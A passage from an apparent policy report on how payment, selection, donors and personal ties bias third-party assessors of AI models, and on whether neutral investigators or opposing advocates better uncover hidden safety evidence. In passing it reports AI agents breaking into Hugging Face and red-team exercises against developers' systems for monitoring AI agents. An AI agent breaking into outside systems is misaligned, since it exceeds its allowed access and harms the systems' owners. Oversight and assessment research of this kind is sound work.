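A developer that picks its own assessor and can decline to invite it back has much the same power over it as a Gujarat plant had over its auditor, so the same incentive applies. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists in every market for third-party audits, and in 2013 they knew of no market where someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. They also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

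The incentive may not work as strongly in AI, so the 29 points are not an estimate of how often AI assessors shade their findings. The Gujarat auditors did routine work for small plants, largely out of public view. AI assessors are few and well known, and outsiders read their reports closely, so they have more to lose from a false one. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but say recent American history suggests it is not enough without a regulator.

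The back-checks are the hardest part to copy, but nobody can pay assessors for accuracy without a trusted second reading. An engineering college could cheaply measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology and get a number close to the truth. Nobody has an instrument that measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A second team may get a higher score just because it tried harder, as OpenAI did on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the second team arrives.

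Some back-checking is still possible. If the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, a second assessor can rerun a sample of the reported tests and repeat the successful attacks. Failed attacks are harder to check, but a contract that Rahman proposed in 2012, mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, could help. Under it, an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, a regulator or a developer's board could plant a known flaw in a safeguard before the assessor arrives. If the assessor missed the flaw or kept quiet about it, the failure would be easy to prove. The method only works for flaws that someone knows how to plant, which probably excludes the ones that worry people most.

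Random assignment also needs adapting. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they all did the same job. AI evaluators specialise, so a lottery for a biology assessor might have only a few entrants. Assessors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must put a lot of work into getting to know a client. A public body could draw from a short list of qualified assessors and keep each one in place for several years. That would give up some randomness but keep the most important benefit here, that the developer doesn't choose its assessor.

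The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Without a comparable threat, honest reports could change AI developers' behavior only through customers, insurers and public embarrassment.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The auditor's reputation did not protect investors in Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. The collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

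Andersen stood to lose more than its audit fee, so a rule about audit fees alone would have left much of the problem unsolved. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of public companies under a nonprofit overseer with the power to investigate and fine them, and restricted the other services they could sell to their audit clients. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the American securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Under the Act, companies still chose and paid their own auditors.

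### Free access without a fee

METR, the most prominent private assessor of AI developers, takes no money from them. Its *Featured Research* page states that it "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments, so OpenAI paid nothing for the ones METR did of it. Donors fund METR, apart from a small part of its income that comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic funding initiative, and an entry of 14 August 2026 on its *Updates* page reports around $71 million in commitments raised in the previous six months.

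METR accepts free use of developers' models, both for its assessments and for its general research and engineering. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep relations with AI companies "cordial". METR could use its donations to buy computing time, but it can't buy access to unreleased models, and a developer that disliked its reports could stop inviting it. METR therefore largely meets the condition on payment but not the one on selection, because its need for continued access gives it an incentive rather like that of an expected contract.

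Some evidence suggests that this has not made METR timid. Its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and in October 2026 METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research. Both times, it publicly reported finding new vulnerabilities. But both companies had agreed to the exercise, so this is weaker evidence of how METR would handle findings that a developer really wanted to suppress.

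METR doesn't always control the scope of its investigations either. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI set the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026). That choice may have been sensible, but even unpaid, honest investigators could miss relevant events outside those dates.

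### Assessors who sell to the developer

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, takes the opposite view of fees. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, turns down unrelated grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer.

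The ban on outcome-dependent fees stops clients from paying only for a good report, but a client can still take its next contract elsewhere. In Gujarat, that freedom gave auditors a reason to be known as lenient. Even so, Apollo's position is reasonable, because an assessor that charges no fees needs donors, and most evaluators can't count on raising as much as METR. But a favourable report from a paid assessor deserves more caution if the developer could easily have hired someone else.

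A firm that sells testing software to a developer and also assesses that developer's models is in a position closer to Andersen's. Doing the assessment for free would not help much, because the firm could still lose the software contract over a harsh finding. The consultancy Accenture has a related conflict. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company, and NPR reported that Accenture already had another relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of its AI tools by businesses. Accenture does better in that work if companies trust Claude, so it has a stake in the result even if its evaluators and sales staff never meet. The press releases did not mention the potential conflict. None of this shows that Accenture would soften a finding, but readers of its findings should know about the other relationship.

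### Donors and friends

Donors affect impartiality less directly, because they are usually not the party under examination. A donor becomes a problem if it would lose money or standing from one of the possible findings. The clearest case is a donor who works for the developer. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described a policy under which METR would consider gifts from individual employees of AI laboratories if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR has since tightened the rule and now cannot accept gifts made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction.

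Dependence on one large donor may also bias a checker, though less obviously. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs the FrontierMath test of mathematical ability, lists on its *Funders* page a gift of $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, on top of almost $12 million from the same source since March 2025. Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing these figures, which allow readers to ask what conclusions Coefficient Giving would prefer and whether it also funds other assessors who might have disagreed.

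Personal ties are harder to measure. METR disclosed in one report that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some AI laboratory staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It is difficult to be blunt about a friend's work. An assessor can keep people with the closest friendships at a developer off a project, but the field is too small to remove every personal tie.

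### A campaign group with no money at stake

Holding a strong view about a developer, or about AI in general, doesn't by itself disqualify a checker. METR's website warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems, yet its findings have supported Anthropic's assessment that some risks are low. But a checker does have a stake in the result if it would lose members or donations, or be embarrassed, by announcing that the developer was right. A campaign group that has long considered a developer reckless could have such a stake and still pass every financial test, because it takes no industry money, wants no contracts and chooses its own targets.

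Its findings can still be useful. In the earlier example of 800 true and 200 false claims, if the group passes only half of the true claims and 2% of the false ones, it passes 400 true claims and 4 false ones. A claim it passes is then 99% likely to be true, which is higher than for a claim passed by the strict checker. Of the 596 claims it rejects, 400 are true, so a rejected claim is still about 67% likely to be true, compared with 80% before anyone checked. Praise from a hostile checker is therefore very informative, but its criticism is much less so unless it comes with evidence that others can examine. For a checker that leans towards the developer, criticism is the more informative result. Readers need to know which way a checker leans to interpret its findings like this.

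### Remedies

One remedy is to ban financial ties between auditors and the firms they examine. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which launched in December 2023, wanted such a ban and wanted auditors to answer only to the public or a regulator, according to Semafor. Two of the people who spoke for the association run companies that audit algorithms. Read literally, the ban would stop auditors from taking fees from the firms they audit, so someone else would have to pay.

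Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund into which leading developers would pay a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. In 2025 that share came to between $10 million and $50 million for a top company, which they compare to what a large listed company pays for its audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, and select and pay them. It would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie wrote that donations were too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR's $71 million weakens that argument for METR, but a fund would still help assessors who are less attractive to donors.

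Pooled funding stops a single developer from rewarding its own assessor, but it does less about interests that all developers share, such as a preference for lenient assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the fund's choices can threaten to leave. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers raised the money and the regulator told the plants which rules applied to them. A fund for AI would be much stronger if developers could neither leave it nor outvote its other members.

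The proposal to rotate assessors looks weaker given Gujarat's experience with plant audits. The state limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, but the reports were still false because the next firm also had to win the plant's business. Rotation can prevent an assessor from growing too close to a developer, but it does little to make the assessor independent unless someone other than the developer picks the replacement.

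Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Brundage and colleagues want to require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and the AEF-1 standard already includes questions about conflicts of interest. METR's admissions about free access and friendships are a good model, while Accenture's silence shows the weakness of voluntary disclosure. But even full disclosure leaves the incentive in place, and readers have to guess how much to discount a finding because of the assessor's conflict.

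Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A waiting period makes it less tempting to please a future employer, but it also keeps skilled people out of a field that has too few of them, so the longest waits should probably apply to those who sign the conclusions. Shares from an old job are still a conflict of interest after the wait, so their owner has to sell them or, if that isn't possible, stay off the assessment.

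The last remedy is standard contract terms, which Brundage and colleagues recommend to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. At present each assessor negotiates alone. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. A former OpenAI researcher said in the same report that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If one assessor insists on a month and another will settle for a week, the developer can hire the second. Common terms would end that competition only if assessors refused worse ones. AEF-1 let readers see how far SecureBio's time with Astra fell short, but it gave SecureBio no way to get more time.

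## Neutral investigators and opposing parties: how each finds facts

Most of the remedies discussed so far try to make the checker neutral. English and American courts instead let each side make its case to a neutral judge or jury. Two biased investigators may find more than a single unbiased one, because each side has a reason to look for what the other would rather hide. Economists have worked out the conditions under which this should happen, and disputes about AI often don't meet them.

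### The two procedures in court

In an adversarial procedure, the parties choose both the issues and the evidence. Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, quote the legal scholar John Jolowicz, who explains that the judge may not summon a witness or demand a document, and may question witnesses only to clear up a doubt about what they said. The lawyer for the side that called a witness questions the witness first, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines, looking for gaps and contradictions. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge examines the witnesses, decides whether to call in the parties, and finds an expert when the case needs one.

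Both procedures need a burden of proof, a rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a civil case the burden usually falls on the person who sues, and in a criminal case on the prosecution. In an adversarial trial it also affects who looks for evidence, because a party that bears the burden must find evidence or lose. An inquisitorial judge can look for the missing evidence herself, but if she finds nothing, she still has to rule against the party that bears the burden.

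Real systems mix the two. Emons and Fluet point out that in civil cases the parties supply most of the evidence even in countries with inquisitorial courts, and that the main difference is how far the judge steers them with requests and questions. American federal judges may appoint their own experts but seldom do. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) identifies wider use of neutral experts as probably the reform that critics of American courts most often propose. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) describes another mixture, proposed for American college hearings on sexual assault. The accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask the witness only the most useful ones.

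An AI assessor that picks its own tests and then judges the results works much like an inquisitorial judge, except that the developer invited it and can decline to invite it again. The closest equivalent to an adversarial procedure is a lawsuit such as California's against OpenAI, in which the plaintiff can demand documents from the company.

### Learning from people who have a stake

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the parties could hide evidence but not forge it. They found that if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, competition may be unnecessary, because a single interested party can reveal everything.

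Suppose a developer has tested a model on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, and everyone knows that it has a score. A developer with a 5 will publish it. Readers can then infer that a silent developer has a 4 at best, so a developer with a 4 publishes too, to avoid being taken for one with a lower score. The same reasoning leads developers with a 3 and then a 2 to publish. Only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can infer that a developer that stays silent has a 1.

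The argument fails if readers don't know whether the score exists. Fluet and Lanzi, drawing on earlier work, note that a party can manipulate what others believe when they can't observe what it knows. AI developers are usually in that position. Few outsiders know how many tests a company ran before choosing which to include in the system card, so if a result is missing, the company might have left out a bad score or never run the test.

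Competition can help readers who lack this knowledge if the parties' interests are opposed enough. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, Milgrom and Roberts's result requires that some party want the truth known, whatever it is. If the model is safe, the developer will show it, and if it is dangerous, a critic will. But this works only if the critic has the evidence, and a rival or campaign group cannot publish a dangerous result that exists only on the developer's computers, even if it wants to.

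In the work just described, the parties already have their evidence. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) considers parties who must pay to produce it. The jurors in this model start with a prejudice and naively treat the evidence as a random sample, although each side shows them only what helps its case. They still reach the decision they would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

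An AI version with invented numbers shows how two selective reports can add up to an accurate one. Suppose a safeguard stops 75% of attacks. A developer and a critic have the same amount at stake and pay the same for each test, so they run the same number of tests, say 12 each. On average, the developer finds nine blocked attacks and reports only those, while the critic finds three successful attacks and reports only those. A naive judge who adds up the reports counts nine blocked attacks out of 12 reported, or 75%, which is the safeguard's true rate.

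The result is much worse if the critic has less money. If it can afford only four tests, it finds one successful attack on average, and the judge sees nine blocked attacks out of ten. If there is no critic, the judge sees a perfect record. The judge is equally naive in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the critic's budget. This is a serious problem for AI claims, since a developer can run thousands of tests on its own computers while an outside critic pays for each one.

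Adding more critics doesn't always make up for this. Kartik, Lee and Suen found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019) that when disclosing evidence is burdensome, one party may disclose less because another discloses more, and an extra party can even leave the decision-maker worse off. Two AI evaluators might both withhold an awkward finding if each expects the other to publish it and face the consequences.

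### Who loses when nobody proves anything

The economist Hyun Song Shin made a stronger claim for opposing parties in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998). He argued that the adversarial procedure does strictly better than an arbitrator who investigates alone, even when that arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. It does better because the judge can use the burden of proof to learn something from a contest that looks inconclusive.

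An example simpler than Shin's theory shows how. Suppose a safety claim is equally likely to be true or false. The developer has an 80% chance of having proof either way, but shows it only if the claim is true. A critic has a 40% chance of having proof, and shows it only if the claim is false. A neutral investigator has a 60% chance, the average of the two, and always reports what it finds.

The judge can still learn something when neither party produces proof. This happens 20% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The claim is therefore three times as likely to be false as true, and the judge should rule against the developer.

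| Procedure | When the decision is wrong | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing parties, developer bears the burden | Claim true, developer has no proof | 10% |
| Neutral investigator | Investigator finds nothing and guesses wrong | 20% |
| Opposing parties, critic bears the burden | Claim false, critic has no proof | 30% |

The adversarial procedure can be the best or the worst of these, depending on who bears the burden of proof. In this simplified version, it has no advantage if the developer and the critic are equally likely to hold proof. It also has no advantage over an investigator who has the same 80% chance as the developer of learning the truth, for instance through full access to the developer's files, because the investigator would then also be wrong in 10% of cases.

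Developers nearly always know more about their models than anyone else does, so Shin's reasoning usually supports placing the burden of proof on them. Letting a developer release a model unless an outsider objects places that burden on the outsider instead. But Shin's reasoning depends on which party would be expected to have proof, and some true safety claims may be impossible to prove with today's methods. If the developer could prove a true claim only 30% of the time, cases in which neither party presented proof would be slightly more common when the claim was true than when it was false. In those cases, a judge who cared only about being right as often as possible would side with the developer. A judge who thought accepting a false claim about a weapon was 20 times as harmful as rejecting a true one would still rule against the developer, because a 46% chance that the claim was false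 would be far too high.

### Why one investigator may stop looking

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an unbiased investigator may still search badly. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a compact version of the theory, in which a decision-maker hires others to look for arguments on both sides. The evidence is hard to verify in a contract dispute, so pay can depend only on the decision. If a single investigator finds good arguments on both sides, the arguments cancel out, and the decision is the same as if the investigator had found nothing.

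Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to tighten the rules for a model, loosen them or leave them alone. A search for reasons to tighten and a search for reasons to loosen each cost 1 and succeed 40% of the time. The regulator changes the rules only if one search succeeds and the other fails.

If an investigator earns a bonus only when the rules change, one search gives a 40% chance of earning it. Doing both searches raises the chance to only 48%, because sometimes both succeed and cancel out. Each search costs 1, and the second adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus would have to be 12.5 to make it worthwhile. The regulator would then pay 6 on average for work that costs 2. Paying the investigator for leaving the rules alone doesn't help, since an investigator who did nothing would collect that money every time.

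Suppose the regulator instead hires two advocates and pays each only if the decision goes its way. Each wins if it finds something and the other doesn't, which has a 24% chance of happening. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to cover each advocate's search, and the two together cost the regulator 2 on average, a third of what the single investigator costs. In general, if a search succeeds with probability *x*, the second search adds *x*(1 − 2*x*) to the single investigator's chance of a bonus. At *x* = 0.5 this is zero, so no bonus of this kind will persuade one investigator to search for both sides.

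Few AI assessors earn a bonus when a regulator acts, but many benefit when their work has visible effects. A team that finds a dramatic attack gets attention, and may lose some of it by showing that another safeguard would have stopped the attack. A flat fee removes the temptation to look no further, but gives the team no reason to search for other safeguards. Professional pride, which this theory leaves out, may be reason enough. Bonuses for accuracy, like those in the Gujarat experiment, would avoid the problem, but they require a trusted second assessment to check the first against.

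*Partisan Advocates* extends Dewatripont and Tirole's theory to contracts that reward the information itself. It concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, because people who already want one side to win need less pay to search for evidence. A campaign group, for example, might test a company's safeguards for free, though the savings are smaller if someone else has to pay to check its findings.

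Beniers and colleagues found a reason to make the two sides take turns. If both search at once and one finds something early, the other can at best restore the status quo. The employer then has to pay for that outcome too, which sometimes means paying advocates who did nothing. If the second advocate starts after the first has reported, its reward can depend on what the first one found. Their example is European budgets, where spending ministries argue for money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. An AI developer could likewise submit its safety case before a critic started work on it. But taking turns slows the decision or leaves each side less time to search, and evaluators who get ten days before a release can't give up any of that time.

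### What partisans spend, and how much they exaggerate

Opposing parties also waste money. Emons and Fluet study a court that must set damages when both parties know the right amount and the judge knows only what such cases are usually worth. Suppose the usual amount is $100,000, and it costs a party $2,000 to testify. If nobody can distort the evidence, the plaintiff testifies only when the right amount is above $102,000, and the defendant only when it is below $98,000. In between, neither can gain more than the $2,000 it costs to testify, so both stay silent and the judge awards $100,000. The parties never both testify, because one party's testimony is enough to show the judge the right amount.

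An inquisitorial judge in their theory can't adjust the testimony to the case in this way. She has to decide in advance either to hear nobody, which is best when accuracy hardly matters, or to order testimony every time, which is best when accuracy matters a great deal. When accuracy matters moderately, she would do better to let the parties choose whether to testify, because they do so only when the usual amount is far from correct.

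Emons and Fluet then let the parties exaggerate, at a cost that rises more and more steeply with the size of the exaggeration. The judge expects this and corrects for it, so the awards are still accurate whenever someone testifies, but the parties have spent money on distortion. Suppose testifying costs a party $2,000, and exaggerating by $20,000 costs another $10,000 in expert fees and the like. If the judge orders one party to testify, it exaggerates by $20,000 and spends $12,000 in all. If she orders both to testify, she gives each party's testimony half the weight, so each exaggerates by half as much, which costs it $2,500. Hearing both then costs $9,000 in total, which is less than hearing one. When exaggeration is a major expense, testifying is otherwise cheap and the judge knows little in advance, ordering both parties to testify is better than letting them choose whether to, however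 much accuracy matters.

A regulator could use this result by requiring a report from a critic along with the developer's safety case. Each side would expect the other's report to limit the effect of any exaggeration. But the parties' silence would be less informative than in Emons and Fluet's courtroom, where both know the truth. An outside critic may say nothing about a dangerous AI model because it never had a chance to examine the model.

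Partisan evidence can also be less accurate because it consists of extremes. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare a court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who takes an average. The parties start with better information but the investigator is neutral, and neither procedure is better in every case. Suppose seven runs of a test of dangerous capability give scores of 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62 and 95. The average is 65. If the developer reports the 58 and a critic reports the 95, a judge who splits the difference gets 76.5, which is higher than six of the seven scores. A judge who wants to know how the model usually performs needs the average, though the critic's figure may be the one that matters if the aim is to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model.

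### Whether the judge can follow the argument

Even if both sides have all the evidence, they may disagree about what it means. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz study a court that must choose between two explanations of the same facts. They give the example of American merger trials, in which opposing economists predict prices with rival calculations that the tribunal could not have produced itself.

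A judge who could always tell which explanation fitted the evidence better would force both sides to offer the best one, because any slanted explanation would lose to a slightly less slanted one. But a judge who makes mistakes will sometimes choose the worse explanation, and a side gains more by winning with a slanted one, so both sides have a reason to slant. In the theory, each side's chance of winning is proportional to how well its explanation fits, raised to a power that measures the judge's skill. If the developer's explanation fits three times as well as the critic's, the critic wins half the time at a power of 0, when the judge is choosing at random, 25% of the time at a power of 1, and less than 4% of the time at a power of 3. When one side can slant its explanation more easily than the other, decisions favour the side with the more extreme and less likely explanation. This bias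 disappears as the judge gets better at telling the explanations apart or as more evidence comes in.

The argument over Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was easy for an outsider to follow once the results from both harnesses were public. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a scarce weapons specialist is much harder to judge. It depends largely on whether experts who heard few new ideas from the model would have recognized a good one. A judge with no training in virology could be persuaded by either a critic's alarming interpretation or the developer's reassuring one, and so needs a neutral expert even if the opposing parties supply all the evidence.

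Fluet and Lanzi found that cross-examination, which is supposed to help the judge by exposing what a party left out, can by itself make decisions worse. In their simplest case, a plaintiff has shown enough evidence to win but may have hidden something. The defendant's lawyer questions her to make her look dishonest, which sometimes exposes a real omission and sometimes discredits an honest witness. The total risk of a wrong decision stays the same, but some of it moves from the defendant to the plaintiff. Because the plaintiff now has less chance of winning, she puts less effort into finding evidence, and decisions become less accurate.

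If the plaintiff's own lawyer can question her again after cross-examination, or the judge does so instead, the risk of error for a given body of evidence is lower than without cross-examination. But the plaintiff still has less reason to gather evidence, so the overall risk of error may rise or fall. Similarly, an AI developer that expects critics to attack every published test, and has no chance to answer them, may publish or run fewer tests. A right of reply is easy to provide and gives an honest company some protection, though it can also help a dishonest one recover from criticism.

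### Three hidden test results

The procedures also differ in how likely they are to uncover what a developer has hidden. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has withheld three bad test results, and an investigator's chance of finding each one doesn't depend on whether it finds the others. A hostile critic working from outside has a 20% chance of finding each result, and a neutral investigator with access to the developer's files has a 60% chance. A hostile critic with full access looks harder than the neutral investigator and has an 80% chance.

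| Who is looking | Chance of finding each result | Chance that all three stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile critic outside the company | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 |
| Neutral investigator with access | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 |
| Hostile critic with full access | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 |

If the only investigator is an outside critic, the developer has a better than even chance of hiding everything. Giving that critic full access cuts the chance to 0.8%. A neutral investigator with access is less motivated than the critic, but the developer's chance of hiding everything is still only 6.4%, an eighth of what it is with the outside critic. Access can therefore matter more than hostility, although hostility still helps a lot among investigators who have access.

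Four outside critics could roughly match the neutral investigator, with a 6.9% chance that everything stays hidden, but only if they searched independently. Critics who all read the same system card and test the same public model will tend to miss the same things. Outsiders may also have no way to find the results, for example because they come from a version of the model that the company never released. Outside critics would then fail, however many there were, unless somebody leaked the results.

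The example counts only what each searcher finds, but a hostile critic may also report problems that aren't there, describing an abandoned test as a cover-up or a harmless omission as a lie. Someone else then has to read the same files to separate the real problems from the false ones, so a critic's access is much more useful if a neutral judge has it too.

### Choosing a procedure for AI claims

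Fact-finding by opposing parties needs a well-funded opponent, and AI developers have few. Rival developers have the money and the skill, but Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 by agreement, and rivals share an interest in undemanding standards. Campaign groups are more willing to challenge developers but have much less money. A state can force a company to hand over documents, but California sued only after the incidents it complains of had happened. Claims about biological weapons may have no natural opponent at all, since the future victims don't know who they are and the few qualified critics may already work with developers.

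The opponent also has to see the evidence. A company has good reasons not to let a rival examine an unreleased model or a campaigner read instructions for making a pathogen. It can more easily admit a neutral investigator, and this is the best argument for neutral investigation of AI claims. Someone able to use the access gets it, nobody has to find and pay an opponent first, and the judge is spared two sets of exaggerations. *Which is better* (Thomas, 2023) also quotes Ray Finkelstein, an Australian judge, as saying that opposing lawyers routinely attack testimony whether or not it is true and exploit each other's incompetence.

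Dewatripont and Tirole offer the strongest reply, which is that a single investigator may stop at the first respectable answer, and nobody else in the process has a reason to ask what it missed. Their argument applies especially when the developer chose the investigator and expects to work with it again. OpenAI's search for the cause of Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score shows how persistent a party with a stake can be, and a critic might be just as persistent in investigating a low score on a test of weapons knowledge.

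Supporters of using opposing parties can cite that persistence and Shin's result that a judge can learn from a party's silence. But if one side can afford three times as many tests, the outcome may depend mostly on their budgets. The critic would then need public money and access close to the developer's own, or the developer would win easily while appearing to have passed a hard test.

These arguments favour a neutral investigator when a claim has no capable opponent, when only one outsider can safely see the evidence, or when the judge can't follow a technical argument. Opposing parties should do better when both sides have money and access, the evidence lies in many places, and the judge can tell a good explanation from a bad one. The conditions that favour opposing parties may already nearly hold for claims about public models, such as a score on a benchmark that anyone can rerun.

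Emons and Fluet suggest that an active judge could match the procedure to the dispute, refusing to hear trivial ones, ordering both sides to give evidence on grave ones and leaving the rest to the parties. For a claim that a model can't help build a weapon, the developer could bear the burden of proof and file its argument first. A vetted critic with the same access would then try to refute it, the developer would reply, and a neutral panel with its own technical staff could order another test before deciding. This would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense only where a mistake could kill people. If the developer can safely admit just one organisation, that organisation could assign one team to attack the claim, another to defend it, and a colleague from neither team to write the conclusion.

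## Experiments on investigators, advocates and hired experts

Economists who favour having opposing parties gather evidence, instead of a neutral investigator, assume that advocates search harder and that a judge can allow for what each side leaves out. Researchers have tested both assumptions by randomly assigning people to roles. No experiment has compared the two approaches on AI safety claims, so the nearest evidence comes from mock trials, laboratory disputes and the files of real offenders.

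### Law students buying facts

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reports an experiment with 104 first-year law students that tested whether advocates search harder for facts. The students worked on a case in which a man called Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down, and the question was whether Adams had acted in self-defence. The students could use points to buy facts from the researchers in five rounds, and each extra fact took more points than the last. They then chose which facts to send to the judge.

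The researchers told half of the students to act as advocates for one of the two men, and said that their earnings would depend partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and these students' earnings did not depend on the verdict. Each student also learned whether the student on the other side was an advocate or neutral. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the evidence a student found favoured that student's side.

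When the evidence was balanced or favourable, advocates and neutral students bought similar numbers of facts. When only a quarter of it was favourable, advocates bought about 26 facts on average and neutral students about 20. Each of those averages comes from only 16 students, and the numbers are noisy. For example, which man the evidence favoured should not have mattered to neutral students who faced another neutral student, but they bought 19.0 facts when most of it favoured one man and 23.5 when most of it favoured the other.

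Advocates sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their own side, while neutral students passed on facts for each side in roughly the proportions they had found. The table shows the share of the judge's facts that favoured a given side, by type of investigator.

| Who investigated | 25% of facts found favoured that side | 50% did | 75% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral students | about 25% | about 50% | about 75% |
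| Two opposing advocates | about 36% | about 50% | about 64% |
| An advocate for that side and a neutral student | about 33% | about 60% | about 88% |

Two advocates made lopsided evidence look more even because the one with the weaker case bought more facts. That advocate bought 27.5 facts on average, about seven of them favourable, while the advocate with the stronger case bought 17.0, about 13 of them favourable. If each sends the judge only the favourable facts, about 35% of the facts the judge sees support the weaker side, close to the 36% in the experiment. If both had bought the same number, the figure would have been 25%.

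Lind and colleagues regard this as protection against bad luck. Early evidence can be lopsided by chance, and the adversarial procedure gives the person it hurts a reason to keep looking. They acknowledge that if the early evidence was right, the judge never sees the full strength of the better case. The experiment can't show whether the protection outweighs this drawback, because it measured how well the judge's evidence matched what the students had found and had no correct verdict to compare it with. A developer whose tests mostly went badly would also have a reason to keep testing until the record looked more even.

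The pairing of an advocate with a neutral student most resembles a commissioned evaluation, in which a developer argues its case, a neutral assessor reports honestly and nobody argues the other side. In the experiment, this pairing shifted the judge's evidence about ten percentage points towards the advocate, whatever the starting point. An honest assessor therefore doesn't cancel out a developer's selective reporting. The shift may be smaller in practice when developers publish findings that hurt their case, or larger when they can run far more tests than the assessor.

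Opposing advocates didn't give the judge more information, either. Each kind of pair presented an average of 18 to 20 different facts, with no reliable difference between the kinds. On this evidence, the main benefit of advocates is that someone looks for more evidence when the first results look bad for their side. When the claim is that a model is safe, the first results usually look good for the developer, so the critic would have that reason to look for more.

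Advocates may also misread their own evidence. Those who faced another advocate passed on slightly more facts that hurt their side, and Lind and colleagues suspected that they had mistaken these facts for helpful ones. Spamann (2024) traces later experiments on how a role biases judgement to Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) and Babcock and colleagues (1995), who randomly assigned students to one side of a legal dispute. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) replicated that work. Practising lawyers also favour their own side when predicting how their cases will end, but they partly choose whom they represent, so their predictions alone can't show that the role causes the bias. If an assessor assigns its own teams to attack and defend a safety claim, each team may likewise come to believe its side too strongly.

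### Hidden facts and useful clues

The students could buy any fact, but AI developers can hide facts. Block, Parker and colleagues (2010) studied hidden facts in experiments over several years, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, which first appeared in 2000. Two people disputed a stake in front of a referee. One of them deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that would discredit him. Under the adversarial procedure, the referee stayed passive until the decision. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the referee ran the search for facts.

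The inquisitorial procedure uncovered more and led to more accurate decisions when only the person in the wrong knew anything about the discrediting fact, but the adversarial procedure did better on both counts when the other party had a clue to it. This is probably because an opponent with a clue knows what to ask about and has a strong motive to ask, while an opponent without one has no better idea than the referee what to look for.

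Both situations occur in AI. If a developer never mentioned a worrying test outside the company, critics have no lead to follow, which favours a neutral investigator with access. If a customer saw an AI agent misbehave, or a former employee remembers an abandoned test, an opponent has a lead to pursue. A neutral investigator could ask critics, users and former staff for leads before deciding what to examine. That might combine the advantages of both procedures, though this would need testing.

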